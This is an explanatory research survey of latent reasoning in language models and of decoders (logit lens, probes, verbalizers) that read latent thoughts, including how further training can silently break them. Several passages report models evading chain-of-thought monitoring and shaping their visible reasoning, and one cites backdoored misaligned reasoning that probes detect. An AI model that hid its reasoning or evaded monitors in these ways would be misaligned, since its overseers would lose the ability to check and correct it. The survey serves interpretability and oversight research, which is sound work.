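# How continued training moves latent reasoning codes away from token meanings, and what that does to the decoders that read them

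## What latent reasoning is and what is used to read it

In latent reasoning, a language model keeps some of the steps between a question and its answer as vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of writing them out in words. Most reasoning models write their intermediate steps as ordinary text, called the chain of thought, which they take back in as input and which people can also read. People can't read vectors this way, so they need a decoder, a tool that turns a vector into a label or a sentence, to find out what the model is working out.

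Researchers usually fit a decoder to one saved version of a model, but developers often keep training the model afterwards, which can change how it represents the same content. The old decoder will still produce labels, but they may be wrong. How likely this is depends a good deal on how the model makes its vectors and on the kind of decoder.

### One step, with a word and without

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in its vocabulary has an embedding, a vector that stands for the token at the input. In the notation of Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, the model takes the embeddings e(x₁), …, e(xₜ) of the text so far and passes them up through its layers. Every layer computes a new vector at every position, and any of these vectors is a hidden state, or activation.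 Call the last layer's vector at the latest position hₜ. The output layer, a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns hₜ into a probability for every possible next token:

P(next token) = softmax(W hₜ)

Softmax rescales the raw scores to be positive and add up to one. The model then picks a token, say "twelve", looks up its embedding, and uses that as the input at the next position.

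The chosen token preserves very little of hₜ. A choice among 50,000 tokens carries at most about 16 bits, while hₜ holds hundreds or thousands of numbers. Later positions can still attend to earlier hidden states, but each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so information from a late layer reaches an early layer only through the chosen token. A long calculation therefore has to pass through words repeatedly, which is a large part of why the chain of thought is worth reading.

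Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which Hao and colleagues developed at Meta, feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input embedding instead of choosing a token. It does this between two special markers, one that opens the latent stretch and one that closes it. If the opening marker is at position i, the inputs are e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁ and so on until the closing marker, after which ordinary embeddings resume. Each fed-back vector is a latent thought. With n latent thoughts, the model makes n + 1 passes through all its layers before it has to produce a word, so a twelve-layer model with six thoughts goes through 84 layers.

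A pretrained model needs further training to reason with latent thoughts. Hao and colleagues start from solutions written out in words and replace the written steps in stages. At stage k, latent thoughts replace the first k steps, with a fixed number of thoughts per step. The training loss is computed only on the remaining text, so the latent thoughts have no targets of their own and are trained through the gradient from the later text. Hao and colleagues point out that this objective encourages a thought to help predict what comes next rather than to compress the sentence it replaced, which could be a rather different task.

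Their experiments used GPT-2, a small model, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver must find a path through a branching graph. They stopped the latent reasoning early and made the model continue in words. The continuations suggest that one latent thought can hold several candidate next steps at once, much as a breadth-first search keeps several branches open. If so, a single word could not fully describe that thought's vector.

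### How far the vectors leave the vocabulary

According to *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026), surveys divide latent reasoning methods into two types. Token-wise methods put continuous vectors where tokens would go, and layer-wise methods carry a latent state through the network's layers. How far the vectors can stray from the embeddings of actual words also matters to anyone trying to read them.

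Soft tokens stray least. *Soft Thinking* (2025) replaces the picked token with a weighted average of token embeddings, using the model's own probabilities as weights. If the model gives "six" a probability of 0.6, "seven" 0.3 and "eight" 0.1, the next input is

0.6 e(six) + 0.3 e(seven) + 0.1 e(eight)

An average of this kind always lies in the convex hull of the embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted sums with non-negative weights that add up to one. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning method for training such models, attributes models' ability to use soft tokens without extra training to the fact that these averages stay within the hull.

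*Soft Thinking* presents the mixture as a way to explore several lines of reasoning in parallel. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) disputes this. Its probing experiments found that models rely mostly on the most probable token in the mixture when they predict the next step. If that holds, that token is a fair first reading of a soft token, at least in a model without further training on soft inputs.

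Continuous thoughts give up the averaging. Coconut's rule is simply zₜ = hₜ₋₁, where zₜ is the input at position t, and nothing keeps that vector inside the hull. *CODI* (2025) also connects the last hidden state straight to the next input but trains the model differently. The same model learns a teacher task, in which it writes its reasoning out, and a student task, in which it reasons in continuous vectors, and a third loss term pulls the student's hidden activation at one key token towards the teacher's:

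L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

The Greek letters are weights that the experimenter sets. The third term constrains the combined effect of the latent thoughts by the time the model reaches the key token. Like Coconut, CODI does not specify what each thought contributes. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), a study of misaligned reasoning in such models, states that continuous thoughts have no inherent textual interpretation.

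Some methods fall between soft tokens and continuous thoughts. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) computes the next input from both the previous hidden state and the probabilities over the vocabulary, on the grounds that the raw hidden state is a poor match for an input layer that takes embeddings. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the output layer during reasoning with a lightweight projector, which maps the hidden state into embedding space without computing a distribution over the vocabulary. The paper tests this method on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and reports the best results among soft-thinking methods when each model gets 32 attempts at a problem.

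Another approach is recurrent depth, in which a looped model runs the same block of layers several times before it emits a token. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that sends the output of layer 3 back to layer 2, so that the data pass through the pair three times. The path is then 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which gives the four-layer network a depth of eight. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Its scores on reasoning benchmarks kept improving with more computation, sometimes dramatically, up to a load equivalent to 50 billion parameters.

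The vectors passed around the loop don't have to resemble word embeddings. But the loop ends at every position. The model still picks a token there and takes it as the next input, as usual, whereas a Coconut model can go through many positions without producing a token.

### The tools that read them

The simplest decoder is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer W to an intermediate vector hₜ to show which tokens score highest. It can be applied directly to Coconut. Hao and colleagues note that softmax(W hₜ) can still be computed during latent reasoning, although the model does not use it there. Training never scores this distribution for latent thoughts, so it does not directly reward them for matching the right word.

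A linear probe is a small classifier for one property, such as whether an intermediate result is even. It multiplies the vector by learned weights, adds a constant and outputs yes or no. Training a probe requires labelled examples, and it can detect only the property it was trained on.

A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's hidden states in free text. Its descriptions are hard to check because nobody has the true answers to train on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) addresses this by adding a second model, a reconstructor. The verbalizer turns a hidden state h into a text z, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild h from z alone. The two are trained together to minimize the squared distance between h and its reconstruction. Their score is the share of variance explained,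 which is 0 for always guessing the average vector and 1 for a perfect copy. The paper's autoencoders scored roughly 0.3 to 0.4 after a warm-up on text summaries, and between 0.6 and 0.8 at the end of training.

These figures are for ordinary hidden states, largely from Anthropic's Claude models, not for latent thoughts. The warm-up is still relevant to latent thoughts. Without it, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never been trained on a hidden state in place of an embedding, and a Coconut model has to adapt to much the same mismatch. The descriptions also contain made-up details. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Because the loss rewards only good reconstruction, the two models could in principle develop a private code, using words in a sense that no outside reader would guess.

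An auxiliary decoder is trained alongside the reasoning model to turn each latent thought back into text. Developers can add the decoder's error to the reasoning model's training loss, which penalizes the model for latent thoughts that the decoder cannot turn into text.

The tools respond differently when the model changes. The logit lens has no parameters of its own, so it always uses the current W, even if the latent thoughts have drifted away from W. A probe or a verbalizer keeps its fitted weights. An auxiliary decoder adapts to the model for as long as the two are trained jointly.

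### Checkpoints and outcome rewards

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Two checkpoints of the same model can give the same answers but differ internally.

Much of the training between checkpoints is now outcome reinforcement learning, which rewards the final answer and sets no target for the steps before it. For written reasoning, this is partly a deliberate safety choice. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains the company's view that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its chain of thought if training rewards only results and nobody grades the chain itself. Written reasoning also has to use words that had meanings before the reinforcement learning began, while nothing comparable ties latent thoughts to existing meanings.

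A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model answers the same question several times, a grader gives each answer a reward r, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If the model gives four answers and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the steps that led to the right answer more likely and the steps that led to the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If three of the four answers are right, each right answer gets about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage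 is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

In the basic form of GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same score, so the method doesn't measure how much each step contributed or evaluate what it meant.

### Why the question is current: GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth. The report relied on an anonymous source (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is the informal name for reasoning in vectors that people cannot read. Several safety researchers were alarmed, though some who spoke to Kahn (2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

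Pachocki replied on the social network X that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim observes that he did not deny the use of recurrence. Pachocki gave a bound on how much computation happens between one token and the next, and a loop counts the same as extra layers on that measure. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model that runs twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. The same post quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's objection that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable number of loops, set low for now and easy to increase.

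If the reporting is right, Astra's loops run along the depth of the network and it passes no more state from one position to the next than an ordinary model does, so it is not a Coconut-style model. It also writes a chain of thought. Kahn describes looped models as producing no natural-language output except the final answer, which is true of the passes inside a loop but not of Astra as a whole. Raschka, who writes on how language models work, notes that reusing layers does not by itself suppress visible reasoning. Reusing layers may let a model write fewer reasoning steps, but so does making the model bigger.

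OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after the report, describes a substantial decrease in monitorability, meaning how well a second model can tell from the chain of thought what Astra has been doing. OpenAI attributes most of the decline from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to shorter and less informative chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. When Astra reasons at length, the gap between the two models mostly closes, although it persists in two of the test environments.

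The same document shows that Astra is far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its chain of thought looks like when a user asks it to. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra met the user's condition 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This ability grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the difference in controllability, but that statement does not cover the shorter chains.

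Pachocki's essay lists three causes of the wider decline, none of them architectural. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and conversation, much of which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining has made them much more capable without written reasoning. The system card cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can manage without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold.

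Extra depth would push in the same direction as better pretraining, and OpenAI compares whole models, so nobody outside the company can tell from these comparisons how much of the change is due to the loops. The trend has continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that the successor model is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

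OpenAI's response makes decoders matter for ordinary models as well as latent ones. The system card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives to reading the chain of thought, and Pachocki wants to scale up the training of monitors with direct access to a network's internals.

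## How well latent thoughts can be read at a single checkpoint

A decoder that reads latent thoughts poorly after further training may have read them poorly before it, so to measure drift, researchers need to know how readable the thoughts were at a single checkpoint before that training. Readability varies with the task, the model and the measure. Most of the evidence comes from small models that learned latent reasoning from solutions written out in words, which probably makes their vectors easier to read than those of models trained in other ways.

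### Measuring token alignment

Token alignment is the degree to which people can read a latent thought through the model's own vocabulary. The most direct measure is the cosine distance between a latent thought z and a word's embedding e:

d(z, e) = 1 − (z · e) / (‖z‖ ‖e‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

Another measure is how high the logit lens ranks the expected word, such as "30" when a problem calls for 10 × 3. The result depends on the cutoff, which differs between papers. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the top token is right, while *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) accepts anything in the top 10. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), which studies ordinary hidden states, accepts the top 100 at any layer and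 at either of two positions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 30 layers, random rankings would pass that test about 11% of the time.

The same paper uses a tuned lens, a logit lens with a correction fitted for each layer so that its predictions match the model's final output. The correction gives a less biased view of the middle layers, but its weights may stop fitting if the model is trained further.

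Recovering a whole reference trace is harder because every step of a known solution has to appear in a workable order. A lens that finds each step 90% of the time, independently, will recover a four-step solution only 66% of the time.

The last common measure is the accuracy of a fitted probe, which can detect information in directions that the output layer ignores. High accuracy shows that the information is in the vector, but not that the vector resembles any word.

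These measures can give conflicting results for the same vector. Suppose a latent thought has a cosine of 0.20 with the embedding of "30" and at most 0.10 with every other embedding. Its cosine distance from "30" is 0.80, which looks like poor alignment. But if the model has tied weights (the same matrix for its embeddings and output layer) and the embeddings have equal lengths, the logit lens ranks "30" first. With untied weights, the two matrices differ, so a vector can match the output row for "30" without being very similar to the token's input embedding.

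### Tasks that don't need the latent thoughts

Before reading a latent thought, it makes sense to check whether the model needs it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (about ten times larger). Each trained model used six latent thoughts. The tasks were two similar sets of logic puzzles, ProsQA and PrOntoQA, and GSM8k-Aug, a set of elementary word problems with solutions written as equations.

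They inserted the marker that ends latent reasoning after zero to five thoughts and compared the resulting answer with the one the model gave after all six. On the logic puzzles, the models rarely needed any latent thoughts to reach the same answer, while models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of their reasoning. On the word problems, every model needed at least some of its latent thoughts.

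Hao and colleagues found that Coconut's first latent thought on ProsQA puts most of its probability on one candidate. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, that candidate is the model's final answer, which undercuts the idea that Coconut solves ProsQA by searching several branches at once in its latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't rule out a search while the model reads the question, and they cite concurrent work in which models trained from scratch on latent reasoning do search in parallel.

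To see how much the latent thoughts add, they also trained models that could each answer directly, after reasoning in words, or after latent reasoning, using the same weights. On the logic puzzles, direct answers came within 0.4 percentage points of latent reasoning. On the word problems, latent reasoning beat direct answers by at most 5.9 points, and in the CODI version of Llama it did 2.4 points worse. The *CODI* paper reported a gain of 24.7 points, but over a separate model that was never trained on the written solutions, so most of that gain seems to come from the training data.

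### Finding the solution in the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe read the latent thoughts only on the word problems. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each, and the model must find the total time. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the logit lens shows 3 and 10 near the top at one position and 30 at the top at the next. Later it shows 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70, the answer.

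They automated this kind of reading with a search that works backwards from the answer. For each step of a known solution, the search checks whether the step's input numbers appear among the top 10 tokens at earlier positions. It ignores plus and minus signs, which the latent thoughts rarely encode.

In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the search found the reference solution in 54% of the problems that the model got right. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the search take numbers straight from the question raised it to 93%. For the other three models, the figure was 65% to 71% with the question's numbers and 8% to 17% without them. The often-quoted range of 65% to 93% therefore depends on letting the search use the question's numbers. This rule is fairly generous but reasonable, because a model that can look back at the question doesn't need to copy its numbers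 into a latent thought.

To check whether the rule was too generous, they searched for solutions borrowed from other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of five borrowed solutions turned up only 2% to 8% of the time.

On problems the models got wrong, the search still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. In those cases, the vectors encoded an incorrect solution more strongly. So finding the right steps in the latent thoughts does not guarantee that the model followed them, and a monitor that searches only for the expected solution could miss a more strongly encoded incorrect one.

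The search needs a known solution, which a monitor usually won't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore built a second method, forward chaining. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each latent position and looks for arithmetic that could have produced it from the question or earlier steps. Then it changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes as the arithmetic predicts. If a step is 10 × 3 = 30, changing the 3 to a 4 should turn the 30 into 40.

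The test covered 460 problems, with three such checks per step. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, forward chaining found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when one successful check per step was enough, and for 67% when all three had to succeed. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. Coconut's rate was also as much as 49 points lower with the larger Llama model than with GPT-2, while CODI's rate changed by at most 8 points.

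Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the good results may be a by-product of training on written solutions, and that the logit lens may work less well on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Their own four models already differ somewhat in how widely they spread probability across tokens. In three of them, the top 10 tokens hold at least 90% of the probability for a typical problem, while in the CODI version of Llama it takes the top 5,000 to reach that share.

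### Testing whether the model uses what the lens finds

Neither method shows that the model uses the numbers found. Dilgren and Wiegreffe build on the result of an earlier experiment that tested this in a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B. The experiment used activation patching, which overwrites a vector inside a running model to see whether the answer changes.

The problems had three steps. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, each of the resulting 8 recruits 2 people, and the question is how many people there are in the end. The intermediate values are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. The logit lens decoded the first intermediate value from the third of the six latent vectors and the second from the fifth. It gave both values high probability even in problems the model got wrong.

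The experimenters then replaced the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems. Accuracy held up if those problems shared the same intermediate value and dropped notably if they did not. Replacing the fifth vector could also steer the model to a particular wrong answer. If the replacement stood for 20 instead of 16, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave such answers much more often than with a random vector, although it often still gave its original answer.

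In a further test, the numbers in the question were blurred so that the model almost never answered correctly. Putting the original latent vectors back restored accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally, and averaged vectors with the right intermediate values worked just as well. This is good evidence that the two vectors carry the values the lens finds in them. However, the test only used templates with exactly two intermediate steps, and the incomplete recovery shows that the model also gets much of what it needs directly from the question.

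A value can also be readable in more places than the model needs it. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on a task with a known state at every step. The state starts at x₁ and then follows the rule

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

On problems with two steps, both the logit lens and a probe could read the intermediate state s₂ at all six latent positions. Liang and Pan then ran the model on a question with x₂ altered and patched in hidden states from the correct run. Patching at the marker that opens the latent stretch restored accuracy completely. Patching at the first two latent positions restored 70% to 80% in some layers, and patching at later positions had no effect.

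Some of the later copies are useful, though. When Liang and Pan cut the answer position off from every source but one, any one of the first four latent positions was enough to recover most of the accuracy. Patching a single late copy may fail because the model still reads the wrong value from the earlier copies.

Readability also declined as the task got longer. With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate states were decodable. Liang and Pan attribute this to the use of arithmetic modulo 50, in which many different states lead to the same next state. For example, multiplying 3 or 8 by 10 gives 30 in both cases, so the model can often discard earlier states. When they used a prime modulus, where multiplying by anything but zero loses no information, accuracy fell and the intermediate states became hard to decode or disappeared. Because the problems alone can change readability,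 comparisons between checkpoints should use the same problems.

Some swapping experiments found little effect. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) exchanged latent thoughts between unrelated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this changed 8% to 23% of the answers, whereas exchanging written reasoning changed 53% to 75%. They conclude that latent thoughts are placeholders. But they had taught the models latent reasoning on PrOntoQA, the kind of task where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found latent thoughts unnecessary, so the result may not apply to models that have to calculate.

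### Distance from words

Zhang and colleagues also plotted latent thoughts alongside the input embeddings of the entire vocabulary, using principal component analysis, which reduces vectors to the few directions in which they vary most. The latent thoughts of Llama 3 8B lay far from the vocabulary embeddings, both with Coconut training and without any fine-tuning.

Given that second result, the gap on the plot can't show that latent training made the vectors unreadable. Zhang and colleagues compared last-layer states with input embeddings, and ordinary training shapes a last-layer state to score the next token, not to resemble an embedding. A study of drift would have to measure how much the gap grows from one checkpoint to the next.

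Some methods explicitly convert the vectors before feeding them back. *LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix that maps each token's output-layer row as closely as possible to that token's input embedding, and applies it to the last hidden state. Qwen3-14B could use the converted vectors without any training in latent reasoning. When it began with latent steps and finished in words, its accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 70.0% to 73.3%, with about a third fewer tokens.

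The logit lens often decoded the early latent vectors to blanks or line breaks, and later ones to the markers that end the model's reasoning or answer. These tokens roughly indicate how far along the model is, but not what it is working out.

Chang and colleagues made a more even comparison, between latent thoughts and the last-layer states at the end of each written reasoning step. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of vectors arrange the same problems relative to one another. If the rows of Z hold the centered latent vectors and the rows of C the centered states from written steps, then

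CKA = ‖ZᵀC‖² / (‖ZᵀZ‖ ‖CᵀC‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score was high, so the two arrangements are alike. CKA ignores rotation, however: turning every latent thought by the same angle would leave the score at 1 for a perfect match but could ruin a logit-lens reading. When Chang and colleagues applied the output layer directly, the top token was right 38% of the time.

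They also fitted a linear map from the latent thoughts to the written-step states. The map raised the cosine similarity by 0.61 compared with the unchanged latent thoughts, which they take as evidence that latent thoughts are faithful, compressed encodings of the steps. A fairer baseline would be a map that always outputs the average written-step state, because this could also reach a high cosine similarity if the states cluster tightly around one direction. *Rotate2Think* (2026) found such clustering in ordinary reasoning models, whose averaged last-layer states scored about 0.93 on a measure of it.

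The causal tests give more reason for doubt. Removing every latent thought changed only 10.7% of the answers. Transplanting a whole latent sequence from another problem changed 2.5%, compared with 95% for a transplanted written chain. Small targeted edits changed up to 24%, so the model does respond to these vectors but does not depend on them much.

*Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learn to move through embedding space in steps that approximate the jumps between the words of a written solution. Their latent vectors can be compared directly with word embeddings at the input. Despite this training, after ten latent steps in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the cosine distance to the matching word's embedding was between 0.98 and 0.99, roughly what two random directions would give. The ten nearest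 tokens matched the upcoming written reasoning less than 0.3% of the time.

Even so, the hidden states that the model computed from these vectors most resembled states late in the written solution, on average 81% to 91% of the way through for correct answers and 71% to 86% for wrong ones. This is weaker evidence than a decoded step, because finding the closest match always yields some position. It still suggests that a latent thought can move the reasoning forward without resembling any word.

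### The same patterns without latent recurrence

If a readable pattern comes from latent reasoning, it should be missing from a similar model that cannot feed its hidden states back. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) built such a control, Pause-as-Thought, which goes through the same staged training as Coconut but has fixed learned tokens in its thought positions instead of earlier hidden states. They also trained a version of Coconut with the order of the stages partly scrambled. All the models started from GPT-2 Small.

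On ProsQA, Coconut's probability gradually concentrated on the right branch, a pattern that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as a search. Pause-as-Thought, which has no recurrence, showed the same pattern, while the scrambled version of Coconut, which kept the recurrence, showed the reverse. On word problems, correct intermediate values appeared in the logit lens more often for Pause-as-Thought than for CODI. Even a model trained only on written reasoning reproduced some of CODI's step-by-step alternation, while plain GPT-2 scored close to zero.

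Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts at test time. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after.

| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts | ProsQA, without | Word problems, with thoughts | Word problems, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause-as-Thought | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, scrambled stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

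Pause-as-Thought has more readable vectors than CODI, but its performance drops much less when its vectors are removed. The scrambled Coconut does better on word problems without its latent thoughts.

Aswal and colleagues argue against dividing latent thoughts into used and unused. On ProsQA, removing Coconut's latent thoughts had little effect, but strongly amplifying the few directions to which the loss was most sensitive still flipped more answers than amplifying random directions. The model seems to respond to the thoughts when they are present but to have other ways of reaching the answer without them.

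The controls show that a readable pattern is not enough to infer that latent recurrence produced it or that the answer depends on it. The decoded numbers aren't necessarily false, since Pause-as-Thought trained on the same solutions and may well calculate intermediate values at its thought positions. Likewise, a logit-lens score can stay level across checkpoints while the model stops relying on the thoughts being decoded.

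### Monitoring latent and written reasoning

Sometimes a monitor only has to detect one kind of behaviour, without reconstructing the reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether that gets harder when the reasoning is latent. It added a hint to each question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be 1020, and counted the model as relying on the hint if the hint changed its answer to the one suggested. The monitor saw only the run with the hint.

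All four models were versions of Llama-3.2-1B. One answered directly, one reasoned in words, one used CODI, and one used SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI with an auxiliary decoder. Ferreira and colleagues trained them further so that they would rely on hints at comparable rates. They scored each monitor by its AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the probability that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen case of hint reliance above a randomly chosen case without it.

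The best monitor for most tasks and models was a probe on the hidden states at the answer. These are ordinary hidden states, not latent thoughts, so the result is better evidence of how much can be read from a model's final state than of how readable its latent reasoning is.

On word problems, written reasoning helped reveal when the model had relied on a hint, because the answer disagreed with the last calculated step in 79% of those cases and in 4% of the others. A monitor trained on logit-lens readings of the latent thoughts did as well as one using written reasoning. These readings did not help on commonsense questions, where they were mostly unreadable fragments. Written reasoning was not much use there either, since a model can make up plausible support for almost any answer.

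Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is latent. Their results on unfamiliar data complicate this somewhat. Most monitors lost little on a new set of word problems, but the answer probe did worse on new commonsense questions. Its AUROC fell by 0.17, to 0.74, for CODI and by 0.25, to 0.53, for SIM-CoT, but by only 0.05, to 0.76, for the model that reasoned in words. The AUROC was highest, at 0.88, for the model that answered directly, without written reasoning, so the lack of reasoning text can't fully explain the latent models' results.

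Probes can also work on the latent thoughts themselves. Ferreira and colleagues report in *Ulterior Motives* that such probes detected misaligned reasoning in a Coconut-style model with a planted backdoor, even when the model's output looked aligned.

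## Why rewarding outcomes does not hold the code in place

A probe fitted at one checkpoint keeps working at the next only if training leaves the latent code (the mapping from vectors to reasoning content) roughly unchanged. Rewarding the final answer does not ensure this, because a model can change its code completely and still give the same answers.

### Different codes, same answers

Suppose one part of a model writes a latent thought z and a later part reads it. In the simplest case, the later part multiplies z by a matrix R and works out the answer from the result and the question x:

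answer = g(x, Rz)

Now take any invertible matrix T, which means that another matrix, T⁻¹, undoes its effect. Change the writing part so that it produces Tz, and change the reading part so that it multiplies by RT⁻¹. Then

(RT⁻¹)(Tz) = Rz

The function g gets the same input as before, so the model gives every answer with the same probability and earns the same reward. The reward therefore favours neither the version whose thoughts resemble words nor the other versions. This means the code is free to move, but not that it will.

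*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same point about autoencoders, which compress data and then rebuild it. Any invertible remixing of the compressed coordinates leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, provided the autoencoder's decoder undoes it. A coordinate that represents speech in one solution may therefore represent a mix of speech and music in another solution with the same error.

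Written reasoning has a similar freedom. A model could swap the meanings of "add" and "multiply" in its chain of thought if it also swapped them when reading the chain back. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over questions x of D_KL(P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the model gives very little probability to text that people would write. They prove that training on the correctness of the final answer puts no upper limit on this drift, because the reward depends only on the probability of the right answer, summed over all the chains that could lead to it. Supervised training on written solutions does set a limit, since the model has to keep giving those solutions reasonable probability.

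The definition is a loose guide to readability, though. A model that always wrote the same fluent English solution would have a very high drift score, because it would give almost no probability to the other solutions a person might write. A further theorem is that capping the drift also caps the reward, and Sullivan and Koller take it to mean that developers can't keep reasoning readable at the frontier without hurting performance. The loose definition weakens that conclusion. The reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely answer, and that alone makes the drift score infinite, even if the reasoning text stays the same. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, and reply that a text followed by a different answer has changed its meaning.

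The limit for supervised training doesn't apply to latent thoughts that have no targets of their own. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-2 with latent thoughts on word problems, using an ordinary supervised loss on only the answer. During training, the average latent states moved away from the region occupied by written reasoning. However, the training signal reached mainly the first thought, and the model did no better than one without latent thoughts, so the experiment doesn't show a model switching from one working code to another.

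### A probe that fails in two dimensions

A small example shows how changing the code affects a decoder. The vector (1, 0) stands for "add" and (0, 1) for "multiply". A probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, and labels a positive score "add" and a negative one "multiply". The two vectors score +1 and −1, so the probe labels both correctly.

Suppose further training rotates the code by 60 degrees. "Add" becomes (0.50, 0.87) and "multiply" becomes (−0.87, 0.50). The old probe gives them scores of about −0.37 and −1.37 and classifies both as "multiply". If the two operations are equally common, its accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%. Its score for "multiply" is also further from zero than before, so the user can't tell from that score that the code has changed.

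| Rotation | Score for "add" | Score for "multiply" | What the old probe reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1.00 | −1.00 | both correct |
| 30° | +0.37 | −1.37 | both correct |
| 60° | −0.37 | −1.37 | "multiply" for both |
| 90° | −1.00 | −1.00 | "multiply" for both |
| 180° | −1.00 | +1.00 | the two labels swapped |
| 270° | +1.00 | +1.00 | "add" for both |

The model still works because its reading part turns the vectors back by the same angle. A new decoder can also recover the information. At 60 degrees, a probe with weights of 1.37 and 0.37 again scores the two vectors +1 and −1. In this example, the old probe classifies both vectors correctly until the rotation reaches 45 degrees.

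### What a real model leaves free

In a transformer, the layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites the result that this stream has no privileged set of axes, so the neighbouring weights can absorb a rotation of the whole stream without changing the output. In many models this does not extend to every invertible transformation T, because they rescale the vector to a standard length before each layer reads it, which is compatible with rotating the vector but not with stretching it in one direction. *ARO* (2026) adds that the invariance is exact only if the embeddings, every layer and the output layer share the same rotation. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) gives the matching rules for the weights that write to the stream and those that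 read from it.

Decoders differ in how they cope with such a shared rotation. The output matrix W turns along with the hidden state h, and the two changes cancel:

(WT⁻¹)(Th) = Wh

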